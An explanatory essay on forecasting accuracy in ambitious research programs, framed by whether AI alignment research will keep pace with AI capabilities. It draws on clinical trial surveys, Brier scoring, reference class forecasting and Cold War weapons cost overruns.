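# How well ambitious research programs forecast their own success

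## What does it mean for a research program to forecast its own success?

*Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000* (1988), by the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), committed the organisation to eradicating polio by 2000. The virus was still circulating at the end of 2000, and the organisers moved the date to 2005. US President Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961) proposed putting a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade, and Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in July 1969.

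Large research programs often promise results by a given date, and governments, funders and other researchers build plans on those promises. The record of past programs can help us judge how far to believe them. This matters for AI because many plans for developing it safely assume that alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and values their developers intend) will succeed before those systems acquire dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let a misaligned system cause catastrophic harm. That assumption is a forecast of a research program's success, even if it has no number attached. If a plan allows four years for the research, but comparable programs have usually taken twice as long as they promised, then by that record the plan is four years short, and there may be no chance to make up the time later.

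An ambitious research program is an organised effort, with its own budget or staff, to reach a result that nobody yet knows how to reach. Motorway projects don't qualify, though they are expensive and often late, because engineers know how to build motorways. In 1961 nobody knew how to get to the Moon, and Kennedy proposed developing liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until it became clear which was better. Polio eradication is a less clear case. Vaccines already existed in 1988, but no one had yet cleared the virus from the whole world, and the World Health Assembly asked WHO's director-general to promote new vaccines and other new technologies.

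### Targets, forecasts, conditions and slogans

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, ideally with a date, a criterion and a probability. Other statements about a program's future may be targets, conditions or slogans. A target is a date or result that a program commits to aim for, however likely success seems. A condition makes a promise depend on something else, usually money. A slogan expresses an ambition in words that no outcome could contradict.

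Suppose an institute opens in January 2026 to make a vaccine against the common cold, and regulators license one in January 2041.

| Kind of statement | What the institute announced in 2026 | How it scores in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "We aim to have a licensed vaccine by January 2036." | Missed: fifteen years instead of ten. The institute gave no odds, so its judgement gets no score. |
| Forecast | "There is an 80% chance that by January 2036 a regulator will license a vaccine that halves colds in adults." | The event did not happen in time. The penalty is 0.64 on the Brier score, explained below. |
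| Condition | "With $200 million a year, we will have a licensed vaccine by January 2036." | Missed if the money came. No score if it did not. |
| Slogan | "We will end the misery of the common cold." | No score, in 2041 or ever. |

Real promises mix these. Both of the opening examples are targets with a funding condition. Kennedy asked for $531 million in fiscal year 1962 and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the following five years, and he added that if Congress meant to go only halfway, it would be better not to go at all. Anyone can check that condition against the federal budget. The Assembly noted that eradication would depend on political will and on "adequate" human and financial resources, but it gave no figure. If the target is missed, a defender can therefore always say that the resources were inadequate, however large they were.

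Neither promise came with a probability, so the polio miss does not by itself show that anyone was overconfident. A leader might set a date with only even odds of meeting it, because a tight deadline concentrates effort, and that leader should miss half the time. Someone whose own plan depends on the result needs to know how often targets of this sort are met, whatever the people who set them privately believed, and a record of hits and misses is enough for that.

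### The inside view and the outside view

The standard account of where such estimates go wrong comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes an "internal approach", which works from the parts of the particular problem, from an "external approach", which starts from how similar cases turned out. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view.

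*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a man who held both views at once. A team of academics and teachers in Israel was developing a high-school curriculum, and each member wrote down how long the work would take, with answers from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams at the same stage. With some discomfort, he replied that about 40% of them had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team continued and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

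Most of the vocabulary of the subject fits onto this story:

- **Inside view:** forecasting from the details of one's own plan, as the members did on their slips of paper.
- **Outside view:** forecasting from how similar plans turned out, as the expert did when his colleague pressed him.
- **Reference class:** the set of past cases one compares with, here the earlier curriculum teams.
- **Base rate:** the share of those cases in which something happened. About 40% of the teams gave up.
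- **Planning fallacy:** the tendency to underestimate the time a task will take even when one knows that similar tasks ran late. The expert knew, and the team still kept to its plan.
- **Overrun factor:** actual time (or cost) divided by promised time (or cost), so that 2 means twice as long as promised. Eight years against 30 months gives 3.2, and against 18 months 5.3.

The 40% who gave up have no overrun factor at all, a difficulty that statisticians handle under the name of censored cases.

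Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for why inside-view estimates are so reliably too short is partly arithmetic. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the planner ignores it. But with ten independent things that could go wrong, and a 95% chance of avoiding each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. They argued that adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes this, because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original. Wishful thinking may also play a part, though they noted that the error often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating, and later experiments have reproduced it.

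Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the outside view into a three-step procedure called reference class forecasting. His figures for British road building illustrate the steps.

1. Choose a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. For roads he used 172 completed projects.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in the class. Of the road projects, 40% had overrun their budgets by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.
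3. Place the new project in that distribution. A road with an estimated cost of £100 million needs a budget of £132 million if its backers will accept a 20% risk of overspending, or £115 million if they will accept a 50% risk.

At no point does anyone ask what might go wrong with this particular road.

Kahneman and Tversky's method preserves some of the expert's knowledge by adjusting the expert's estimate toward the class average, by an amount that depends on how accurate such estimates usually are. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Shown two manuscripts, the editor can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that 80% into an accuracy index, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies, whereas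 an editor with no skill should predict the average of 4,000.

All of this requires a reference class, which is hard to find for ambitious research. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant past data. Flyvbjerg concedes that precedents are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Kahneman and Tversky suggest a partial solution, which is to compare percentage overruns. Development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in absolute cost, but their percentage overruns are easier to compare because an overrun reflects how realistic the planning was. This would allow a fusion reactor to be compared with a genome project, but only on the fairly large assumption that optimism works in much the same way in both.

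### Scoring a stated probability

When a program does state probabilities, they can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a laboratory is well calibrated, about 80% of the milestones to which it gives an 80% chance will arrive on time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, as when a laboratory gives 90% to the milestones it later reaches and 20% to the ones it misses. A laboratory that gives every milestone 60% and reaches 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects because they are all the same.

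*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, reproduces scores from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, for forecasts made mostly three to five years ahead. The scores imply that the experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average and accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in outcomes.

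The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. A team that gives itself an 80% chance of meeting its date scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A team that abstains by saying 50% scores 0.25 either way. Compared with abstaining, saying 80% improves the score by 0.21 when the team succeeds and worsens it by 0.39 when it fails, so a team that always says 80% beats the abstainer only if it succeeds more than 65% of the time.

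The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they thought. Squaring the gap achieves this. Imagine a team that privately believes it has a 60% chance. If it says 60%, it can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it says 80% to impress a funder, it can expect 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse than abstaining. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures are double the modern ones and run from 0 to 2.)

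Brier also showed that a good score has to beat the score from always forecasting the base rate. In his example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, where lower is better, and the actual forecaster scored about 0.10. A research program's forecasts should likewise be compared with the base rate for programs of its type, with 50% as a stand-in when nobody knows that rate. Judging forecasting skill also takes many forecasts. A team that gives itself an 80% chance of success and fails may have judged its odds correctly, because one in five such teams should fail.

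### Why old promises are hard to score

Very few historical promises can be given a Brier score. Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises. The most basic problem is wording. A 1972 forecast that "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000" is easy to check. The actual figure was about 370 ppm, so the forecast was about 10 ppm too high. A 1964 forecast that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" includes no required accuracy or number of days ahead, so two honest judges could reasonably disagree about whether it came true.

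Most old forecasts don't state probabilities, so we can't tell how well calibrated they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Words like "likely" are too vague to help. Open Philanthropy's review repeats a story that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement.

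The criteria for success also change between the forecast and the assessment, and this can happen without bad faith. Congress was told at the outset that the Human Genome Project would finish by the end of 2005 for about $3 billion. According to NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, it finished two and a half years early for $2.7 billion, in the same 1991 dollars. But the sequence that NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Results* calls complete covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, and a good deal of the genome lies outside those regions. *The complete sequence of a human genome* supplied the remaining 8% of the genome in 2022. Measured from the 1990 launch, the overrun factor is about 0.8 if "complete" means what it meant in 2003, and a little over 2 if it means every letter. The 2003 definition is defensible because most biologists were waiting for the genes. Still,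 the planners changed the project's goals along the way. They revised their first five-year plan in 1993, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*, and drew up another in 1998. The 1993 revision followed unexpectedly fast progress, but a program in difficulty can also revise its goals and then report that it met them.

Scorers add errors of their own. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, and the study's scorers treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast, made in 1975, described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The scorers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser found no sign that the original forecasters or their funders had ever checked the results of even the most prominent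 long-range exercises he came across.

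## How accurate are researchers about their own projects?

Clinical trials avoid most of the problems that make old forecasts hard to score. Before a trial starts, its organisers usually enter its main outcome, planned number of patients and expected completion date in a public registry, where anyone can check them later. They don't enter probabilities, so Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) collected these for *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* by writing to the people in charge of new trials.

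### What 740 investigators expected

From 2013 to 2017 the team searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov every month for trials that had not yet begun recruiting. They emailed the lead researchers of 4,443 trials, and 740 replied. Each gave the probability that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, that it would enrol its planned number of patients, and that it would close by the date first entered in the registry. The team stopped collecting data in June 2019, when about a hundred of the trials had results.

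| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Share that happened | Brier score | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finish on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators' forecasts of their trials' results scored exactly the same as answering 50% every time. Their forecasts of recruitment and timing scored much worse than that. More than half of them put the chance of full recruitment at 90% or higher, and a third put the chance of finishing on time that high. About 6% gave their trial a 10% chance or less of recruiting fully, and investigators this pessimistic about recruitment or timing tended to forecast better than the rest.

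The last column measures discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Investigators were modestly better than chance at predicting which trials would come out positive. They had almost no ability to predict which would finish on time, and the margin of error on that AUC of 0.55 includes 0.5. Of the trials that investigators thought more likely than not to finish on time, 14% did, compared with 13.4% of all trials.

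Someone who knew nothing about any of these trials could have forecast their timing far better. In the registry as a whole, 27.3% of comparable trials finished on time. Suppose an outsider gives that same 27.3% to every trial in the sample. For a trial that finishes on time the penalty is (0.273 − 1)² = 0.529, and for a late one it is 0.273² = 0.075. Since 13.4% were on time and 86.6% were late, the average is

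$$0.134 \times 0.529 + 0.866 \times 0.075 \approx 0.14$$

The investigators' score of 0.52 is nearly four times as bad as the score for forecasting 27.3% every time. Nobody could have looked up that figure in 2014, because it comes from trials registered in the same years and counted in December 2019, but an outsider who had said 40% every time would still have scored 0.19. Even replacing each investigator's answer with the investigators' own average of 72.2% would have lowered the score to 0.46, so whatever the investigators knew about their particular trials made their forecasts of timing slightly worse.

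The registry's on-time rate is twice the sample's, probably in large part because the two figures treat unfinished trials differently. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the registry rate from 7,327 trials that had an actual completion date, which excludes trials still running after their deadlines. In their own sample, they counted those trials as late. If 13 of 100 trials finish on time, 35 finish late and 52 are overdue and still running, the on-time rate is 27% among finished trials (13 of 48) but 13% among all of them. This is a simple form of the censored-case problem, which makes any record that includes only completed work look better than it should.

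The survey has weaknesses. Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, although they and their trials looked broadly similar to a random sample of 100 who did not. Trials that report quickly may also have run more smoothly, and forecasts were somewhat better among the 104 trials for which all the outcomes were known. The investigators had no incentive to think hard about a survey designed to take five minutes at most. Nearly all of them answered in multiples of five, and some may have overstated their confidence. These weaknesses call for caution about the 16-point gap on results, which rests on 104 trials. But the gap on timing is 59 points across 536 trials, and a little more effort from the respondents seems unlikely to have closed it.

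### Planned and observed treatment effects

A trial's protocol also contains something close to a forecast. To decide how many patients to enrol, the planners assume that the treatment has an effect of a certain size, then choose a sample large enough to give the trial a good chance, often 80%, of detecting it. An investigator who fully believes the assumption should therefore put the chance of a significant result at 80%, and one with doubts should put it lower. In the survey, 22% of investigators put it at 90% or more.

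Cancer researchers often express a treatment's effect as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients die or relapse on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. A planned hazard ratio of 0.70 means the researchers are counting on the new treatment to reduce that rate by 30%. Dividing the observed hazard ratio by the planned one gives 1 if the treatment did as well as planned and more than 1 if it did worse.

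In *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011) compared expected and observed treatment effects in 359 phase 3 (large, late-stage) trials, which enrolled 150,232 patients and were run by research groups under the US National Cancer Institute. The median ratio of expected to observed effect was 1.34 in conclusive trials and 1.86 in inconclusive ones. Effects matched the researchers' expectations in only 17% of the trials.

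*‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials* (Zakeri and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up covering 130 trials from the institute's network, published between 2007 and 2017. Only 28 of them found a statistically significant benefit. The median ratio of the observed hazard ratio to the planned one was 1.07 in those trials and 1.32 in the rest. For a trial planned around a hazard ratio of 0.70, a ratio of 1.32 means an observed hazard ratio of about 0.92, which is an 8% reduction instead of the planned 30%. Nearly two-thirds of the protocols contained no justification for the effect size they assumed.

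Zakeri and colleagues conclude that optimism has decreased since the earlier period, but this is less clear than it looks because the two groups of researchers sorted their trials differently. If a trial firmly showed that a new drug was no better than the old one, Djulbegovic and colleagues would have put it in their more accurate group because the result was conclusive, while Zakeri and colleagues would have put it in their less accurate group. That alone would make the later study's successful trials look better. Meanwhile, the share of trials in which the treatment did at least as well as planned fell to 9.8%. If planned effects were unbiased middle estimates, about half of trials should reach them.

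Researchers overestimate effects in cardiovascular trials as well as in cancer trials. In *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, Olivier, Struß and colleagues (2024) compared plans with results in 263 trials from three leading medical journals. Researchers had overestimated the effect in 82% of them. The median planned ratio was 0.72, and the median observed ratio was 0.91.

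In one study, outside review corrected little of this. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, examined the files of 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee had approved and found that 40 had overestimated their effect. The committee had asked only three teams to justify their figures. Its review brought only one trial's planned effect closer to the eventual result, because someone corrected a calculation error. The typical overestimate was small among the cancer trials, which doesn't fit well with the American record, but there were only seven of them.

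### Do investigators believe their own numbers?

The effect a trial is designed to detect may reflect the team's budget more than its beliefs. In *New guidance to improve sample size calculations for trials*, Bell (2018) describes a conversation that most applied statisticians in health research will recognise. The statistician asks what difference the trial should be able to detect, the investigator has no idea, and the discussion confuses what would be important, what is plausible and what the team can afford.

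The temptation to overstate a treatment's expected effect is strong, because doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter. Suppose a team expects a new treatment to lower blood pressure by 5 points, and detecting this would take 800 patients. If the team can afford only 200, it can write down 10 points instead, and the trial will look large enough on paper.

*Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, part of PANDA's online guide to trial design, includes both researchers' overoptimistic opinions and "retrofitting", or adjusting assumptions until the study looks feasible, in its list of reasons why design assumptions go wrong. Benjamin and colleagues similarly suggest that the planners of trials too small to detect a modest effect may simply have been realistic about how many patients they could recruit.

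Cook, Hislop and colleagues (2014), in *Use of methods for specifying the target difference*, surveyed trial-design groups in the UK and Ireland about the most recent trial each had developed, and 34 of 61 replied. The treatment difference each trial was planned around was usually one that patients, doctors or some other group would consider important. Most respondents also thought it realistic, and some said it led to an achievable sample size. The first answer is a further reason not to read every planned effect as a forecast, because a team may design its trial around the smallest benefit worth having without claiming that the treatment will deliver it.

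Benjamin and colleagues asked the 740 investigators for probabilities, which a trial's budget doesn't constrain. The investigators still expected positive results more often than they got them, so some of the optimism is probably sincere. But about 15% of those whose trials had results had given a positive outcome a chance of 10% or less, and investigators that doubtful probably didn't believe the effect sizes in their own protocols. Planned effects therefore most likely exaggerate how optimistic researchers are, by an amount that nobody has measured. This partly defends the researchers' judgement, but a funder who relies on the planned effect could still be misled.

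### Judgements from outside the project

Researchers can be too hopeful about other people's work as well. Connecticut Public's *Scientists Are Not So Hot At Predicting Which Cancer Studies Will Succeed* reports an experiment in which nearly 200 professors, postdocs and graduate students forecast the results of six attempts to repeat published cancer experiments. Most overestimated how well the repeats would turn out. Experts did about as well as trainees, and people who knew the field best did somewhat worse than prominent scientists from neighbouring fields. Benjamin and colleagues also mention a study of neurology trials in which co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were. So having a stake in a project may not be what makes researchers overrate it, at least when they are predicting whether something will work.

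Companies choose among research projects partly by estimating what each will cost and earn, so they have a direct financial interest in getting these estimates right. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, set out to check such estimates for a number of industrial projects. He noted that earlier evidence was scarce but suggested that cost estimates were "extremely inaccurate".

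The best record of outside judgement comes from a Canadian program that assesses ideas for inventors. For a fee of about US$185 in 1995, an analyst rated an idea on 37 points, such as profitability and development risk, and compared it with similar ideas in a library of past reviews. The analyst then gave it an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop), which colleagues discussed at a meeting. Each assessment took five to seven hours. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) used telephone surveys to find that 60 of 559 ideas assessed between 1989 and 1993 had gone on sale.

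| Grade | Ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 38 | 24% |
| C: go forward, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% |

The grades ranked the ideas well, with an AUC of 0.81. If A to C count as forecasts of success and D and E as forecasts of failure, the analysts were right about 79% of the ideas. Calling every idea a failure would have been right 89% of the time but would have missed all sixty successes, while the analysts caught 45. Some inventors may have given up because of a bad grade, but Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate analysis that found this effect to be small. The grades ranked ideas less well in a later group of 465, where only two received an A and the Cs did slightly better than the Bs.

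Calibration was much worse, according to Åstebro and Koehler. The analysts gave grades, not probabilities, so the two researchers had to infer them. They built a statistical model that predicts from an idea's ratings whether the analysts would give it at least a C, and took its output as the analysts' implied chance of success. By this measure, ideas reached the market far less often than the analysts implied. Åstebro and Koehler's explanation is that the analysts focused on the merits of each idea and neglected how rarely ideas of any kind succeed.

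This is plausible, and 103 of the 148 ideas with a C or better did fail. But a C only meant that an idea was worth pursuing for a modest return, so an analyst could give one without thinking the idea was likely to succeed. Before anyone showed the program its success rate, the senior analyst said it expected "less than 10%" of ideas to succeed, and 11% did. Like the curriculum expert in Kahneman's story, the analyst seems to have known the base rate, whether or not it affected the grades.

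### Forecasts by funders

Some grantmakers now record probabilities and check them afterwards. At Open Philanthropy, staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) analysed the 743 predictions, out of 2,850, that staff had by then marked true or false. About half came true, and the Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

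The staff were well calibrated over most of the range. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. The staff were weaker at discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Prieto reports Muehlhauser's guess that this is because discrimination requires research into each question, and the staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. The results may also overstate their accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually decided whether it had come true, and another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Many of the events, such as hiring staff or renewing a grant, were also much easier to predict than a research result.

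GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at a charity evaluator, where 198 of the 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023 had resolved. Events that GiveWell's researchers thought likely happened slightly less often than forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. Timing was the larger problem, and the researchers concluded that they and the organisations they fund are often too optimistic about timelines. They also fell behind on work needed to score their own forecasts. In January 2022 they gave a 60% chance that their estimate of a water program's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but they had not updated the estimate by then, so they could not score the forecast.

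There is less evidence about research proposals. In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, recruited twenty experts to review five proposals in the life sciences. Each expert estimated one project's chances of reaching two agreed milestones. Wu reports in *Predicting Progress* that most reviewers liked the method, but the pilot tested the procedure, not the reviewers' accuracy. Wu suggests that public funders could add such forecasts to their normal reviews and score them once the projects end.

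### Better at ranking than at dates

The records with stated probabilities are easier to compare if one splits the Brier score into three parts. The first is the score a forecaster would get by assigning every case the event's actual rate in that sample. A penalty for miscalibration is added to that score, and a credit for discrimination is subtracted. Benjamin and colleagues published the penalties for the trials, and Prieto published the credit for Open Philanthropy. The other entries below are calculated from the formula and are approximate.

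| Forecasts | Score from always giving the true rate | Penalty for miscalibration | Credit for discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: positive result | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Trials: full recruitment | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Trials: finish on time | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Open Philanthropy: grant outcomes | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The investigators knew something about which trials would succeed, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Their date forecasts had very large errors, and they had no useful knowledge about timing to offset them. The Canadian analysts' grades fit the same pattern, since the analysts sorted good ideas from bad ones well but never had to say when an idea would reach the market.

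Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves investigators' forecasts of dates much closer to the average than their forecasts of results. If the AUC is taken as the chance of ranking a pair correctly, the correction's accuracy index is about 0.5 for results and 0.1 for dates. If an investigator reports a 90% chance of a positive result, the corrected forecast is about halfway between 90% and the average of 43%, or roughly 68%. If the same investigator reports a 90% chance of finishing on time, the corrected forecast is about 21%. These figures are rough because the rule was meant for quantities such as book sales, but a funder who ignored the investigator's date and used the average for similar trials would lose very little accuracy.

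## Do more ambitious projects run further over their estimates?

Most clinical trials follow a routine that hospitals know well, even when the drug is new. We might expect a program with no such routine to estimate even less accurately. The classic evidence comes from *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. It compared early and late estimates for 22 American aircraft and missile systems of the early Cold War.

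### Twenty-two military systems

Marshall and Meckling calculated an overrun factor for each system by dividing the latest available estimate of the cost of producing one aircraft or missile by the earliest estimate. The raw factors averaged 6.5, and one missile's was almost 58.

Raw factors exaggerate the estimators' mistakes. Prices rose by an average of 28% between the first and last estimates. The military also usually bought far fewer units than it had planned, and small production runs cost more per unit. Suppose an estimator expects 1,000 missiles to cost $1 million each, and the military ends up buying 200 at $3 million each. If the original estimate implied a cost of $1.5 million each for 200 missiles, the corrected factor is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2, instead of 3. Marshall and Meckling corrected for both prices and output. Because the output correction requires judgement, two analysts did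 it separately.

| Type of system | Number | Raw average | Adjusted average, analyst A | Adjusted average, analyst B | Adjusted range, analyst A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo planes and tankers | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Fighters | 9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.9 |
| Bombers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Missiles | 6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 to 14.7 |
| All | 22 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 to 14.7 |

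The median adjusted factor is about 1.5 for both analysts, well below the averages, because a few missiles and one bomber pull the averages up. (The paper's text gives the average increase as 240 to 300%, but its table implies 140 to 220%.) The data are rough because some programs were unfinished or cancelled, so their "latest" figure was still an estimate. Marshall and Meckling thought their factors were more likely too low than too high.

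They attributed the differences between types to technical ambition. New cargo planes mostly used engines and other parts already in use, while missiles needed new guidance computers and unfamiliar propulsion. To check this, they asked technical experts to grade the size of the technical advance each program sought. On analyst A's figures, the average factor was 1.3 for small advances, 1.8 for medium ones and 5.0 for large ones. On analyst B's, it was 1.4, 1.7 and 3.4.

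The contrast between large advances and the rest depends on a handful of systems. Four of the ten programs that sought large advances had factors of only 1.0 or 1.1 on analyst A's figures. For three of these, the earliest available estimate came from fairly late in the program, when engineers knew much more. Without those three, the average for large advances rises to 6.7 for analyst A and 4.4 for analyst B. However, the experts may have known how the programs had gone and remembered the troubled ones as more daring than they were, which would exaggerate the contrast.

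Schedules overran by less than costs. Marshall and Meckling had usable dates for ten of the systems, and all ten were late, by two years on average and five at worst. Development took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average, and 2.5 times in the worst case. Spending wasn't held below the original plan for any of the ten, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the delays. Performance came closer to predictions than cost or schedule did, because contractors faced heavier penalties for missing technical requirements than for being late or expensive. When a design ran into trouble, they usually accepted delays and higher costs to protect its performance. Most systems still fell a little short in some respect, often reliability.

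### Bias and scatter

Marshall and Meckling distinguished two faults in the estimates. The first is bias, meaning that the estimates were too low on average. Some of the bias was probably deliberate, since contractors wanted to win orders. The second is scatter, meaning that the size of the error varied greatly from one system to the next. Multiplying every estimate by the average overrun factor removes the bias but leaves the scatter.

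Suppose three programs each promise a result in four years but take five, six and thirteen. They take eight years on average, an overrun factor of 2, so the corrected forecast for each is eight years.

| Program | Promised | Actual | Compared with the promise | Compared with the corrected forecast of 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year late | 3 years early |
| B | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years late | 2 years early |
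| C | 4 years | 13 years | 9 years late | 5 years late |
| Average | 4 years | 8 years | 4 years late | On time |

After the correction, the early and late errors cancel out, which removes the bias. But the average miss, ignoring direction, only falls from 4 years to 3⅓, and the forecast for program C is still off by five years. The example also favors the method, because the correction comes from the same three programs it is applied to. A forecaster would have to take it from earlier programs and hope the new ones were similar.

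The same thing happens with the real systems. Multiplying all 22 early estimates by analyst A's average factor of 3.2 would make 16 of them too high, and the worst missile would still cost 4.6 times its corrected estimate. A separate correction for each grade of technical advance works well for small advances, where the factors ran from 1.0 to 1.7, but less well for large ones, where they ran from 1.0 to 14.7. In this sample, the more ambitious programs had both more bias and more scatter, and the scatter is harder to plan around.

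Company laboratories also had trouble estimating costs. *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) covers 144 projects from five of them. Even in the laboratory with the most accurate estimates of total project cost, the best straight-line fit to the initial estimates explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs. In another laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates, but a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimates.

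At that second laboratory, projects suggested by customers cost 1.27 times their estimates on average, compared with 2.02 for ideas from the marketing department and 2.20 for those from the laboratory's own staff. Meadows and Marquis thought this was probably because customers tend to ask for modifications to existing products, while researchers propose harder problems. They didn't measure the projects' difficulty, so this is only indirect evidence about ambition.

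### First-of-a-kind plants

RAND later collected better data on new technology, this time from private industry. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, studied 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of which used a process that nobody had tried at commercial scale. They had 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of the work, so they could see how the estimates improved. They removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the plant was meant to produce.

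| When the company made the estimate | Estimates | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | 49% | 23 points |
| Second stage | 18 | 62% | 23 points |
| Third stage | 30 | 78% | 15 points |
| Fourth stage | 27 | 83% | 12 points |
| With detailed engineering complete | 24 | 93% | 8 points |

The standard deviation measures scatter, which is roughly how far a typical estimate lies from the average. Both bias and scatter shrank as projects progressed. At the research stage, the average estimate was about half of the eventual cost, although the industry conventionally treated such estimates as accurate to within 40% either way. Doubling those early estimates would have made the average about right, but the standard deviation would then have been nearly half the cost of the plant. These figures are imprecise because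 only seven estimates came from this stage. Merrow and colleagues reported averages, not medians. The 106 estimates ranged from less than a fifth of the actual cost to 10% above it.

One study measured ambition as the share of a plant's estimated cost that would go to commercially unproven steps. With other features of the plant held constant, each extra 10 percentage points of unproven technology lowered the ratio of estimated to actual cost by nearly three percentage points. If a company's estimates for a fully proven plant typically cover 90% of the actual cost, its estimates for a plant that is half unproven would cover about 75%.

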